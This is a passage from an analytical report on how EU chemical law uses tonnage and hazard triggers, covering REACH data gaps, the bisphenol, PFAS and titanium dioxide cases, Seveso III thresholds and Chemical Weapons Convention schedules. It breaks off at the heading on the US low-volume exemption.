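The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) lists four studies on these points between 2012 and 2017. The consultancy RPA describes its part in RPA's *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*. The last deadline for low-tonnage registrations was still to come, so RPA could not use real dossiers. It built a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values many times over, to simulate a population of substances and the companies that would register them. For each option the model estimated:

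- how many hazardous substances the tests would detect;
- how many cases of disease or environmental damage this might prevent, and their value in euros;
- what registration would cost, including the burden on firms with several substances to register.

An earlier round of this work compared six ways of requiring more data, either by moving tests down from Annex VIII or by narrowing the Annex III concession. The benefits exceeded the costs for all six, and the differences between them were small. The Commission reached no firm conclusion on which was best, because the study might have underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits to customers. RPA then refined the method and tested five options for requiring more data, as well as removing the Annex III concession and extending the safety report. All had a higher ratio of benefits to costs than the existing rules.

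The Commission still put off the decision on hazard data, because it first wanted to know whether small firms could afford the extra requirements. Its 2020 review used real registrations this time, but covered only the safety report for known CMR substances.

The estimated cost was low. A safety report would cost an average of about €17,000 per substance and a median of about €12,000, mostly for assessing exposure and talking to customers. All 294 substances would cost just under €5 million, of which manufacturers and importers would pay €3.2 million and their customers €1.8 million. These figures exclude further studies of persistence and build-up in living things, which would add an average of €29,000 for the few substances that needed them.

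The European Commission compared this cost with what customers already spend. Other EU laws require a factory that uses a carcinogen to assess the risk to its workers, and without a safety report it has to rely on the general information in the safety data sheet. The Commission estimated that this assessment costs each customer €1,500 to €3,500 per substance and use. It then divided the €5 million by the 3,952 customers who would have to contribute information to new assessments, which gave €1,261 each. Since that is less than €1,500, it judged the reports economically justified.

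The benefits exceed the costs by only a small margin, and only if the supplier's report replaces nearly all of the customer's own assessment. Workplace law would still require the customer to look at its own site. If the report saved half the work, each customer would gain €750 at the low estimate and €1,250 at the middle estimate of €2,500, both below the break-even figure. But the substances had 9,918 customers in total, and if all of them benefited, the cost would fall to about €500 each.

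Using standard figures for what people would pay to avoid illness, the Commission also calculated that the reports would pay for themselves if they prevented two premature deaths or 13 cases of cancer. Those are small numbers for 294 substances, of which 163 are carcinogens, but the Commission had no estimate of how many cases the reports would prevent. After the UK left the EU, British officials published a similar review, *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs for substances* (2023). They declined to do this calculation because no data linked the reports to illnesses avoided. They found 262 CMR substances in the band and a cost of about £3.7 million, and proposed no change while the government was redesigning its registration rules.

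The Commission concluded more firmly that the extension was "highly recommendable" and affordable for most companies, though it could not rule out that some would withdraw a substance from the market.

The extension would improve the handling of known hazards but would not uncover new ones. A company would write its report from the Annex VII data, with no new toxicity tests, so nothing would change for the invented solvent at 6 tonnes.

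### Required data that companies do not supply

REACH requires much more data at higher tonnages, and the best evidence on whether companies supply it comes from Germany. BfR, the federal risk assessment institute, audited dossiers for the German Environment Agency (UBA) in two rounds, one for each of the two highest tonnage bands. It checked eight "endpoints", or properties a dossier has to cover. Four concern health (toxicity from repeated doses, mutagenicity, harm to the unborn and reproductive toxicity), and four concern the environment (two kinds of degradation, build-up in living things and toxicity to wildlife).

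For the top tonnage band, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, examined 1,814 dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2014. They first checked whether each dossier contained the standard study for each endpoint. Many companies had instead argued that they did not need the study, or had used substitute data, and the researchers checked those arguments in two further steps. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, followed the same plan for the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. They screened 2,053 dossiers submitted by March 2017 and then drew a random sample of 500 for the further checks.

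The results below are averages over the eight endpoints. Those for the top band come from a summary by BfR (2018).

| Tonnes a year | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 31% | 32% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

These numbers are shares of endpoint entries, not of dossiers. Suppose auditors check eight endpoints in each of ten dossiers, and 19 of the 80 entries fail. The average failure rate is 24%, but the 19 failures could all be in three dossiers or be spread over all ten.

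The share of dossiers with at least one fault is much higher than the average failure rate per endpoint. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, toxicity to wildlife had the worst record, with 46% of entries non-compliant. Every dossier has one entry for that endpoint, so at least 46% of dossiers were faulty. If failures fell on dossiers at random, the share would be about 1 − 0.76⁸, or 89%. Careless companies probably make several mistakes in the same dossier, so the real figure should lie between 46% and 89%. In the top band, the worst endpoint had a failure rate of 61%, so at least 61% of those dossiers were faulty.

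The undecided entries matter most for reproductive toxicity, one of the most serious kinds of harm. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, trained auditors working from the dossiers found 14% of the reproductive toxicity entries compliant and 9% non-compliant, and could not decide on the remaining 76%. Usually an undecided entry relied on studies that did not follow the standard test guidelines, or needed a deeper scientific analysis than the project could carry out. Some of those studies may still be good.

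The table does not show that the largest producers are the most careless. Companies in the top band have to supply more information, and the auditors checked older dossiers in that band. The auditors also revised their method before the second round so that they could decide more cases. Neither round covered dossiers below 100 tonnes.

Standard tests are rare in these dossiers. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, Oertel and colleagues found an accepted guideline study of the registered substance itself in 12% of entries. In 57%, the company relied on an exemption or substitute data. The most common approach was read-across, which uses test results from a chemically similar substance. The auditors accepted 61% of read-across arguments, rejected 17% and left the rest undecided.

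Companies can fairly answer part of the criticism, because REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort and legislators may have intended companies to rely heavily on read-across. The German categories are also not official ECHA findings. The auditors mostly checked whether justifications met the formal requirements, and a closer scientific review could change an entry's category in either direction. But a missing justification is still a fault, and the industry has accepted that it needs to improve. In 2019 its European trade association, Cefic, launched a plan for member companies to re-examine and update their dossiers.

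### Why faulty dossiers get through

ECHA's completeness check, the only check it makes before sales begin, catches few problems. In June 2016 ECHA supplemented the automated check with a manual review for irrelevant content and missing justifications. In the first months it rejected 42 newly submitted dossiers, about 0.5% of the total. The German auditors, who examined the content of the entries, found fault with 24% to 32% of them.

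ECHA examines the data themselves only in the later compliance check, which covers a sample of dossiers. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%, to be met by the end of 2023 for dossiers for 100 tonnes or more and by the end of 2027 for those below.

These checks can also stall because the substance has not been clearly identified. ECHA adopted 152 decisions in 2016 after evaluating dossiers, and in 70% of them it asked the company for better information on what the substance was. Without that information, nobody can be sure that the company's toxicity studies apply to the product it sells.

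A higher tonnage band therefore obliges companies to supply data, but they do so only if somebody checks. A company that leaves out an expensive study saves money immediately and may not hear from ECHA for years.

### The case for light duties at low volume

There are good reasons for asking less of small producers. The first thing to consider is the price of the tests. The Commission's 2020 review gives these prices for single environmental studies:

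| Study | Price |
|---|---|
| Breakdown in surface water | €20,759 |
| Long-term harm to water fleas | €21,218 |
| Long-term or reproductive harm to birds | €41,248 |
| Breakdown in sediment | €55,217 |
| Breakdown in soil | €60,804 |
| Build-up in aquatic animals | €62,150 |

A company that sells 5 tonnes of a substance a year at €10 a kilogram has annual revenue of €50,000. One study from the bottom half of the table would use up all of that revenue, and the company would probably drop the product. Its customers might then switch to a safer substance or to another untested one.

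This affects small firms most, because they have fewer products over which to spread the cost. But the argument is weaker for the safety reports on CMR substances. Of the 929 companies that would have to help produce them, 82% are large, and large companies would bear about 83% of the manufacturers' and importers' costs. Half of the companies would pay €1,050 or less.

More tests would also mean more animals. The screening study for reproductive harm normally uses four groups of rats, three given different doses and one untreated. With eight pregnant females in each group, one study takes 32. Running it for all 4,901 substances in the lowest band would take about 157,000 pregnant rats, plus males and pups. Existing data and exemptions would lower the number, but it would still be very large.

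The benefit per test is probably lower too. Botham and colleagues accept that few people are likely to be exposed to large amounts of a low-volume chemical over a long period. They propose studying these substances more cheaply with "new approach methodologies" such as cell cultures and computer models. In the higher bands, regulators accept such methods only if they match the results of animal studies. At 1 to 10 tonnes there is mostly no animal study to replace, so even roughly sorting substances into higher and lower concern would be an improvement.

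They also see a risk that cell tests with too many false alarms could lead to restrictions on useful, harmless substances, so they want researchers to calibrate the methods on well-studied chemicals first. The proposal is still attractive because it would reduce the number of hazards that the tonnage trigger misses, using a fraction of the money and animals.

### What can still change

In April 2026 the Commission decided not to propose a revision of REACH. The safety report for low-tonnage CMR substances therefore remains recommended but not required, as it was in 2020. Article 14 sets the 10-tonne limit for the report, and only the European Parliament and the Council can amend the articles, on a proposal from the Commission.

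The data requirements are easier to change because they are in the annexes. The Commission can amend those itself, with the approval of a committee of member states and subject to objections from the Parliament and the Council. In 2015, for example, it replaced an older two-generation study with the extended one-generation study. In 2016 it made tests on cells and tissues the standard for skin and eye irritation, including in the lowest band.

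Those amendments mainly replaced one method with another. A more ambitious amendment would add tests for endocrine disruptors, which are substances that interfere with hormones. According to *EDC Targeted Consultation*, a submission from AmCham EU, the association of American companies in Europe, experts discussed data requirements at each tonnage level in October 2020, and the Commission then developed two options for adding them through the annexes. Such an amendment could cover substances at 1 to 10 tonnes without revising the whole law.

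But the annexes apply only to companies that have to register. Article 6 sets both the one-tonne floor and the rule that each company counts its own tonnage, so amending an annex cannot address substances below the floor or large totals made up of small registrations.

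## What the histories of individual substances show about the hazard trigger

Duties that depend on hazard apply at any tonnage, so in principle they could make up for some of the gaps in registration data. But authorities first have to find the hazard, agree on it and sometimes defend their decision in court, and companies can change their products in the meantime. Bisphenols, PFAS and titanium dioxide each illustrate a problem at a different point in that process.

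All three cases are well known because something went wrong. Few people write the history of a carcinogen that the EU classified, labelled and took out of consumer products without a dispute. The cases can therefore show how the hazard trigger fails, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would have to re-examine a random sample of classified substances to count false alarms and test a random sample of unclassified ones to count missed hazards.

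### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard, transparent plastics and the resins that line food cans. Paper makers also used it in thermal paper, the paper in most till receipts, where it made text appear when the printer heated the surface. Companies make so much BPA that it falls in REACH's top tonnage band, so low tonnage does not explain its later regulatory history.

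In 2016 the EU moved BPA from category 2 to category 1B for reproductive toxicity, and ECHA added it to the candidate list in January 2017. Later that year authorities also identified it as a hormone disruptor. From January 2020 the EU banned thermal paper containing 0.02% or more BPA by weight.

The ban named only BPA, and many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS). A BPA molecule has two phenol groups (rings of carbon atoms with an oxygen and a hydrogen atom attached) joined by a short bridge. BPS has the same two groups joined by a different bridge. The phenol groups develop the text, so BPS works in much the same way. The same groups also resemble part of the hormone oestrogen, which was a reason to suspect BPS.

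ECHA does not add a substance to the list on suspicion, however, and scientists had studied BPS much less than BPA. It added BPS in January 2023, six years after BPA and three years after the thermal paper ban began. Another relative, bisphenol AF, followed on 4 February 2026 because it is toxic to reproduction, according to SGS's *ECHA Expands Candidate List to 253 SVHCs* (2026).

Regulators call it "regrettable substitution" when a company replaces a restricted substance with a similar one that may be just as harmful. Companies can easily make this mistake, and sometimes they profit from it. A close chemical relative usually requires the least change to recipes and machines, and it brings fewer legal duties as long as nobody has established its hazards. The switch to BPS may not have made anyone worse off, but the ban probably improved safety less than regulators intended.

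The EU has started to treat bisphenols as a group. Since December 2024, its rules on food packaging have covered BPA by name, along with any other bisphenol that has a harmonised classification as a serious CMR substance or hormone disruptor. Lawmakers no longer need to write a new ban for each bisphenol, but each one must still be classified before the rules cover it.

A wider restriction is in preparation. Haufe's *EU-Kommission aktualisiert Restrictions Roadmap* describes the draft list of planned restrictions that the Commission presented in July 2026. The list includes hormone-disrupting bisphenols in leather production, textile finishing, PVC products and thermal paper, from which the EU had already removed BPA six years earlier. It is not binding, and the Commission stresses that a listed substance may never be restricted.

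### PFAS and the limits of yearly tonnage

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in rain jackets, frying pans, fire-fighting foam and medical devices. The same bonds make them break down extremely slowly. Studies have linked exposure to some of them to cancer, reproductive problems and weaker responses to vaccines.

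The European Court of Auditors reviewed EU policy on PFAS up to March 2026 in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). It counted about 10,000 PFAS in existence and more than 1,400 in production and use. It concluded that the "no data, no market" principle had remained largely theoretical for these substances.

The tonnage trigger explains much of that failure. According to the audit, quoted in Boursorama's *La Commission européenne sommée de "désamorcer" les dangers des PFAS*, companies make or import most PFAS either in amounts below one tonne a year or as polymers, and REACH requires no registration in either case. The Brussels Times' *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* notes that manufacturers do not have to test one such polymer, PTFE, which coats non-stick pans.

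Yearly tonnage is also a particularly bad proxy for exposure to a substance that does not break down. The amount in the environment depends on how long the substance lasts as well as on how much escapes. If the release stays constant for long enough, the relationship is simple:

amount in the environment ≈ yearly release × average lifetime

Suppose one company releases 5 tonnes a year of a substance that lasts about six weeks, or 0.12 years, on average. The amount in the environment levels off at 0.6 tonnes. A second company releases half a tonne a year of a substance that hardly breaks down at all. After 40 years, nearly 20 tonnes have built up, over 30 times the amount of the first substance, and the total is still growing. If the second company makes only slightly more than it releases, its annual production stays below the one-tonne threshold.

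The EU began restricting individual PFAS in 2006. The auditors found that restricting one takes five years on average, and that manufacturers often replace it with another PFAS already on the market. By the Commission's count, 11 REACH restrictions of all kinds took effect between April 2022 and July 2026, or about 2.6 a year. At that rate, restricting the 1,400 PFAS in use one by one would take more than 500 years. Five countries therefore asked for a restriction on the whole group.

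They announced their plan in July 2021. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, puts the number of substances covered at around 14,000, more than the auditors' count. Greenberg Traurig's briefing *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) covers the later steps. The two ECHA committees in the table are the Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC).

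| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | EU governments ask the Commission for a plan to end non-essential uses of PFAS |
| October 2020 | The Commission promises to phase out PFAS except in essential uses |
| July 2021 | Five countries announce a proposal for a group restriction |
| 2023 | They submit the dossier, and ECHA consults the public from March to September |
| 2 March 2026 | RAC adopts its final opinion |
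| 10 March 2026 | SEAC agrees its draft opinion |
| 19 November 2026 | SEAC adopts its final opinion |

The scientific evaluation is therefore complete, but the group restriction is not yet law. The Commission must still draft an amendment to REACH, which Boursorama expects in early 2027, and the member states will vote on it. SEAC supports a ban on the whole group with exemptions for specific uses, while the countries' original proposal came closer to a total ban. SEAC generally considers an 18-month transition period appropriate.

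The two committees agree that existing rules are insufficient, but they see the exemptions differently. RAC thinks a full ban would reduce emissions most effectively. According to tv3.lt's *„Amžinųjų chemikalų“ yra ir keptuvėse*, it warned that exemptions would add emissions and create an uncontrolled risk. RAC therefore wants companies with exempt uses to draw up PFAS management plans for their sites, label consumer products and report their emissions. SEAC supports such measures, but ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026) reports that the committee lacked enough information to weigh their costs against their benefits.

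The group approach has had its own drawback. Since the five countries submitted their proposal, the EU has opened no new procedure to restrict a smaller set of PFAS. Some member states have adopted stricter national rules rather than wait. A restriction also has little effect if nobody enforces it, and a third of member states told the auditors that they had made no targeted checks on PFAS between 2020 and 2025.

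The rules for food packaging are further ahead. Since 12 August 2026 the EU has limited PFAS in new packaging that touches food, as El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* describes. The limits are 25 parts per billion for any one of certain PFAS, 250 parts per billion for their sum, and 50 parts per million for total fluorine, including fluorine in polymers. A laboratory can measure total fluorine without knowing which PFAS a package contains, so a manufacturer cannot get around the total fluorine limit by switching from one PFAS to another. Total fluorine is also a proxy, but unlike tonnage it measures an element that all PFAS contain.

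### Titanium dioxide and the meaning of "intrinsic"

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, medicines and many other products. In 2016 France's food, environmental and occupational health agency, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a category 1B carcinogen by inhalation. RAC agreed in 2017 that it should be classified, but chose category 2, for suspected carcinogens. Category 1B would have made the pigment eligible for SVHC listing and a quick ban on consumer sales.

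The Commission adopted the category 2 classification in October 2019. It applied to powders in which at least 1% of the material consisted of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The labelling rule took effect on 1 October 2021, according to BKV's *Titanium dioxide classified as non-carcinogenic*.

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and on 23 November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the classification. It found that the Commission had made a "manifest error" in accepting a key scientific study as reliable, and that the classification did not concern an *intrinsic* property of the substance, although CLP requires it to.

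The argument about the study turned on how much dust a lung can clear. If a rat inhales more than its lungs can remove, the dust builds up, and tumours may then result from the sheer load instead of anything particular to the substance. To judge whether the animals had passed that point, scientists have to convert the mass of dust in the lungs into a volume:

volume = mass ÷ density

Titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the gaps between them make a clump less dense than a solid particle. If the clumps are half as dense, the same mass fills twice the volume and brings the lungs closer to overload than solid particles would. The General Court held that RAC had used too high a density in its overload calculation.

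France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, sided with them on 6 February 2025 (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*). The judges nevertheless upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, and *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises their reasons. They criticised the General Court for deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. But they agreed that RAC had failed to consider all the relevant factors when it assessed the study, which was enough to make the classification unlawful.

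The final ruling therefore rested on the handling of one study. The judges did not examine the second reason, about intrinsic properties, because they did not need to. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) maintains that the General Court's interpretation of "intrinsic property" remains valid and may influence how courts read other undefined terms in CLP. Bailleux, in an academic commentary on the judgment, considers the term's meaning a difficult question that the Court of Justice left open.

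According to NextInBeauty Mag's *The Court of Justice of the EU confirms the annulment*, the General Court objected that the supposed effect depended on the particles' form, size and concentration and on lung overload. Many fine dusts that do not dissolve can overload a rat's lungs in large enough amounts. Letting authorities classify a substance on that basis could put cancer warnings on many ordinary powders, but forbidding it would remove the warning even in workplaces where people breathe in clouds of the powder. Whether to classify such a substance is a hard question for any hazard trigger, because hazard is not supposed to depend on the amount of contact, yet here the claimed effect appears only at a high dose and in a particular form.

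Both courts found that the authorities had not properly established the hazard. Neither found that titanium dioxide powder is safe, although BKV's title suggests otherwise. So the courts may have corrected a false alarm, or a real hazard may have lost its warning label because of an error in RAC's assessment.

### How long listing and restriction take

ECHA published the first candidate list in October 2008. The February 2026 update brought it to 253 entries, an average of about 15 a year. Some entries are groups, as ChemLinked's *ECHA Introduces Two Hazardous Chemicals to SVHC List* points out, so the list covers more than 253 substances. It has still grown slowly, given that the Commission expected in 2001 that about 1,400 substances would need special permission. However, authorities also control some dangerous substances through restrictions and other laws without listing them first.

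The most systematic data on delays come from the auditors, and they cover only PFAS. G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne"*, which relays a Euronews report, gives an average of six years to assess the hazards of one substance, in addition to the five-year average for a restriction. Done one after the other, these would take 11 years. Carlos de Prada, a Spanish campaigner, told El Español that hazardous substances in general take more than ten years to go from first identification to a possible restriction. His figure is an estimate, not the result of a study, and PFAS probably take longer than most substances because data on them are so scarce.

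The cases compare as follows:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Assessing the hazards of one PFAS (average) | 6 years |
| Restricting one PFAS (average) | 5 years |
| PFAS group restriction, from announcement to SEAC's final opinion | 5 years and 4 months |
| Titanium dioxide, from proposal to compulsory labels | about 5 years |
| From the listing of BPA to the listing of BPS | 6 years |

The third row includes most of the work on a proposal that covers thousands of substances. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* notes that the five countries spent more than a year gathering evidence before announcing the proposal, and the political stage is still to come. Even if the whole process takes eight or nine years, it will be far quicker per substance than a series of separate restrictions.

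The EU can act faster on serious CMR substances because it can ban consumer sales of them without a full risk dossier. Haufe reports that two updates of this ban have covered 48 newly classified substances since 2022, and that a third, for 26 more, was close to adoption in July 2026. This saves a lot of time after classification but doesn't speed up the classification.

Delays can occur even when authorities have agreed on a hazard. They have identified more than 100 substances as hormone disruptors, PBT or vPvB under various EU laws. The Commission had until 11 June 2026 to add these substances to the list of harmonised classifications in CLP, and it missed the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances*. The companies affected may have up to 18 months to comply once the additions take effect.

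Some companies dispute the original decisions or have newer data that may contradict them. The public consultation on the transfer will be their only chance to object before the classifications become binding. A slower procedure would give them more opportunity to correct a false alarm, but it would also delay warnings about correctly classified substances.

### The dispute over hazard and exposure

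These delays are the best argument for controls based on hazard alone. The uses of a substance can change while an authority is still assessing exposure to it. If the authority must finish that assessment before acting, people can be exposed for years to a substance that everybody agrees is dangerous. The delay is worse for a persistent substance, because a later ban does not remove what is already in the soil and water.

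Environmental groups apply this reasoning to PFAS. In EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026), they call for few exemptions with strict time limits, and for precaution wherever the evidence is uncertain. De Prada adds that people are exposed to many substances at once, so assessing each one separately may underestimate the risk.

People who want exposure assessed first reply that a hazard trigger treats very different uses alike. A worker who breathes titanium dioxide dust all day faces a different risk from someone who lives with white walls, where the pigment is bound into dry paint. Banning both uses would do little for the second person and might remove a useful product. A chemical industry trade association makes this argument about PFAS in UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow PFAS regulation*. It argues that some PFAS are indispensable in certain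 industrial processes and that a blanket ban could harm healthcare and the green transition. It wants the EU to ban only compounds with a proven, uncontrolled risk.

The bisphenol case also supports this side. The ban moved paper makers from BPA, whose risks scientists understood fairly well, to BPS, which scientists knew less about. Limiting how people handled BPA might have been better than switching to BPS, at least until someone had tested BPS.

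The demand for proof is the weak point in the industry's position, because companies do not have to produce safety data on most PFAS. A regulator that waited for proof would leave the least-studied substances on the market longest. The EU's rules before REACH failed for much the same reason. The problem of replacements also supports regulating substances in groups, since a paper maker could not have switched to BPS if the ban had covered all bisphenols.

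But substances in the same group can behave very differently. PTFE is a solid plastic, for example, while some other PFAS are small molecules that dissolve in drinking water. A group restriction will almost certainly cover some uses that harm nobody, so the case for it depends on how bad that error is compared with leaving a harmful use unrestricted. The case is strong for persistent substances, because a company can regain a harmless use, at some cost, once the evidence comes in, but nobody can recover a PFAS from every river it has reached. The case is much weaker for something like titanium dioxide, where the suspected harm depends on heavy exposure to a particular form and stops accumulating when exposure ends.

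The two sides can interpret the same number in opposite ways. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recently confirmed that manufacturers may still use 23 SVHCs in plastics that touch food, and concluded that only melamine's authorisation needed review. CHEM Trust's *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026) reports the finding under a title that questions why any of them are still legal. Someone who wants exposure assessed first would ask how much of each substance passes from the plastic into the food.

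SEAC's opinion on PFAS contains both approaches. For most uses, the ban would apply unless there is evidence that the ban's costs to society outweigh its benefits, so companies that want an exemption need to produce evidence quickly. For eight sectors that SEAC did not assess in detail, including printing, machinery, explosives and military applications, it recommends a temporary exemption for all uses until someone has evaluated them. Companies in those sectors therefore have little reason to hurry the evaluation.

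## Other ways to combine two triggers, and the errors each allows

A law with two triggers can impose a duty when a case meets either trigger, or only when it meets both. Requiring both can let seven times as many dangerous cases escape the duty as requiring either one.

### The arithmetic of two imperfect triggers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quantity trigger misses 20% of dangerous cases and a hazard test misses 30%. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so the test does equally well on cases above and below the quantity threshold.

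Under an **either-trigger** rule, one trigger is enough to bring in the duty. A dangerous case escapes only if both triggers miss it:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

Under a **test-above-threshold** rule, the law requires the hazard test only for cases above the quantity threshold, and the duty applies only if the test finds a hazard. Some AI rules have this form, with training compute as the quantity. Now a dangerous case escapes if either trigger misses it:

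1 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.44, or 44%

The either-trigger rule does worse than the test-above-threshold rule on false alarms. If the quantity trigger wrongly catches 10% of harmless cases and the hazard test wrongly catches 5%, the either-trigger rule catches 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, of harmless cases. The test-above-threshold rule catches 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

Harmless cases usually outnumber dangerous ones, so it helps to turn the percentages into counts. For 1,000 substances, of which 50 are dangerous, the results are:

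| | Either trigger | Test above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances caught, out of 50 | 47 | 28 |
| Harmless substances caught, out of 950 | 138 | 5 |
| Hazard tests needed | 865 | 135 |

The quantity trigger applies to 135 substances, 40 of which are dangerous. The either-trigger rule requires testing the other 865, while the test-above-threshold rule requires testing only the 135.

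The either-trigger rule therefore catches 19 more dangerous substances, but it also produces 133 more false alarms and requires 730 more tests. That is seven false alarms and about 38 tests for each extra dangerous substance. Seven false alarms seem acceptable if each leads to an unnecessary warning label, but might not be if each leads to an unnecessary ban.

The 6% figure depends heavily on independence. If the hazard test misses every dangerous case that the quantity trigger misses, 20% escape the either-trigger rule, and the hazard test has added nothing. In general, if both triggers miss a share *s* of dangerous cases:

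- *s* escape the either-trigger rule;
- 20% + 30% − *s* escape the test-above-threshold rule.

With full overlap, *s* is 20%, so the test-above-threshold rule misses 30% of dangerous cases instead of 44%. The two rules are then only 10 percentage points apart. Before adding a second trigger, a regulator should ask whether it draws on different information from the first, because two triggers that rely on the same missing data will fail on the same substances.

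The calculation assumes a single quantity threshold for everything. A law can also set a lower threshold for more hazardous substances.

### Seveso III and its sum of fractions

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, aims to prevent major accidents at sites that hold dangerous substances. It is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Sites with large stocks fall into a lower tier, and those with the largest into an upper tier, where operators must also produce a detailed safety report.

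Each hazard class has its own "qualifying quantity" for each tier, and some named substances have their own figures:

| Substances on site | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| H1: acutely toxic, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| H2: acutely toxic, category 2, or category 3 if inhaled | 50 | 200 |
| E1: most toxic to aquatic life | 100 | 200 |
| P5c: ordinary flammable liquids | 5,000 | 50,000 |
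| Phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make plastics | 0.3 | 0.75 |

For dioxins, the upper tier starts at one kilogram. Upper-tier thresholds vary by a factor of up to 50 million, depending on the hazard.

If no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity, the operator divides each stock by the quantity for its class and adds up the fractions. The site is covered if the sum is 1 or more. For a site with 3 tonnes in class H1 and 30 tonnes in class H2, the lower-tier sum is:

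3/5 + 30/50 = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The site is in the lower tier, although neither stock alone would put it there. For the upper tier, the sum is 3/20 + 30/200 = 0.3, well below the threshold of 1.

Each tonne in class H1 adds 0.2 to the lower-tier sum, ten times as much as a tonne in class H2. The sum is thus a crude version of KEMI's risk formula that uses the stock on site in place of exposure. Because the fractions are added together, an operator can't avoid the duties by holding small amounts of many toxic substances.

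Seveso III counts the largest amount likely to be on site at one time. This suits its purpose better than yearly tonnage would, because an accident can release only what is on site. A factory that uses 500 tonnes a year of an H1 substance but never holds more than 4 tonnes scores 0.8 and stays outside the lower tier.

Some dangerous sites still fall outside the directive because operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of an H1 substance, 3,000 tonnes of a P5c liquid and 60 tonnes of an E1 substance, each with only one hazard. The site scores 0.6 on each sum and is not covered, even though a fire in the flammable liquid could release the other two substances. The quantities also apply to each establishment separately, so the directive covers neither of two neighbouring sites that score 0.6 each.

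The sum can also produce false alarms, because it doesn't account for how safely a site stores its stock. The directive's one small allowance for location lets operators ignore a stock of 2% or less of the qualifying quantity if it is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For an H1 substance in the lower tier, 2% is 100 kilograms.

Seveso III takes its hazard classes from CLP. When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2010, it noted that any reclassification under CLP would automatically change which sites the law covers. If a substance moves from acute toxicity category 2 to category 1, the score of a site with 10 tonnes of it rises from 0.2 to 2. This keeps the law in line with the science, but a classification mistake also affects every site that holds the substance.

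### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and monitors peaceful work with chemicals that could go into them. It lists these chemicals in three schedules. The criteria for listing include toxicity and past use in chemical weapons, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Schedule 1 contains agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

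Within Schedule 2, more dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds. The declaration levels below are from a British government guide, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), and the inspection levels are from *Thresholds*, by India's treaty authority, NACWC. Both refer to the amount a site produces, processes or consumes in a year.

| Schedule 2 chemicals | Site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
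|---|---|---|
| Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Rest of part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

Declaring a chemical is much less work for a site than hosting an inspection, and the treaty requires declaration at a tenth of the quantity that triggers routine inspections. A site that uses 5 kilograms a year of a chemical marked with an asterisk in Schedule 2 has to report it, so the authorities know about it, but the site doesn't face routine inspections under that schedule. A regulator can set a lower threshold for one duty in this way whenever that duty is much lighter than another.

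Inspections for Schedule 3 chemicals, which include the First World War weapon phosgene, start only at 200 tonnes a year. Under Seveso III, 0.3 tonnes of phosgene puts a site in the lower tier. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Seveso III counts the amount held on site and the treaty counts yearly production. A leak of a few hundred kilograms could kill people living nearby, but routine treaty inspections at that level would cover a great many ordinary plastics plants. The right threshold therefore depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent, as well as on how toxic the substance is.

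Schedule 1 uses quantity as a ceiling. Countries may transfer these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* gives the limit as a total of one tonne at any time.

The treaty also makes its thresholds harder to avoid. NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-2* explains that a site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next one, so cutting production for a single year doesn't remove the duty. The treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires governments to report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, including imports and exports. These totals place no duty on any one site, but they can show that a country's use is large even when each user's share is small.

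The treaty also has a trigger based on quantity alone. Inspectors may visit a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are not on any of its schedules, because such a plant might be able to switch to making weapons agents.

### The US low-volume exemption

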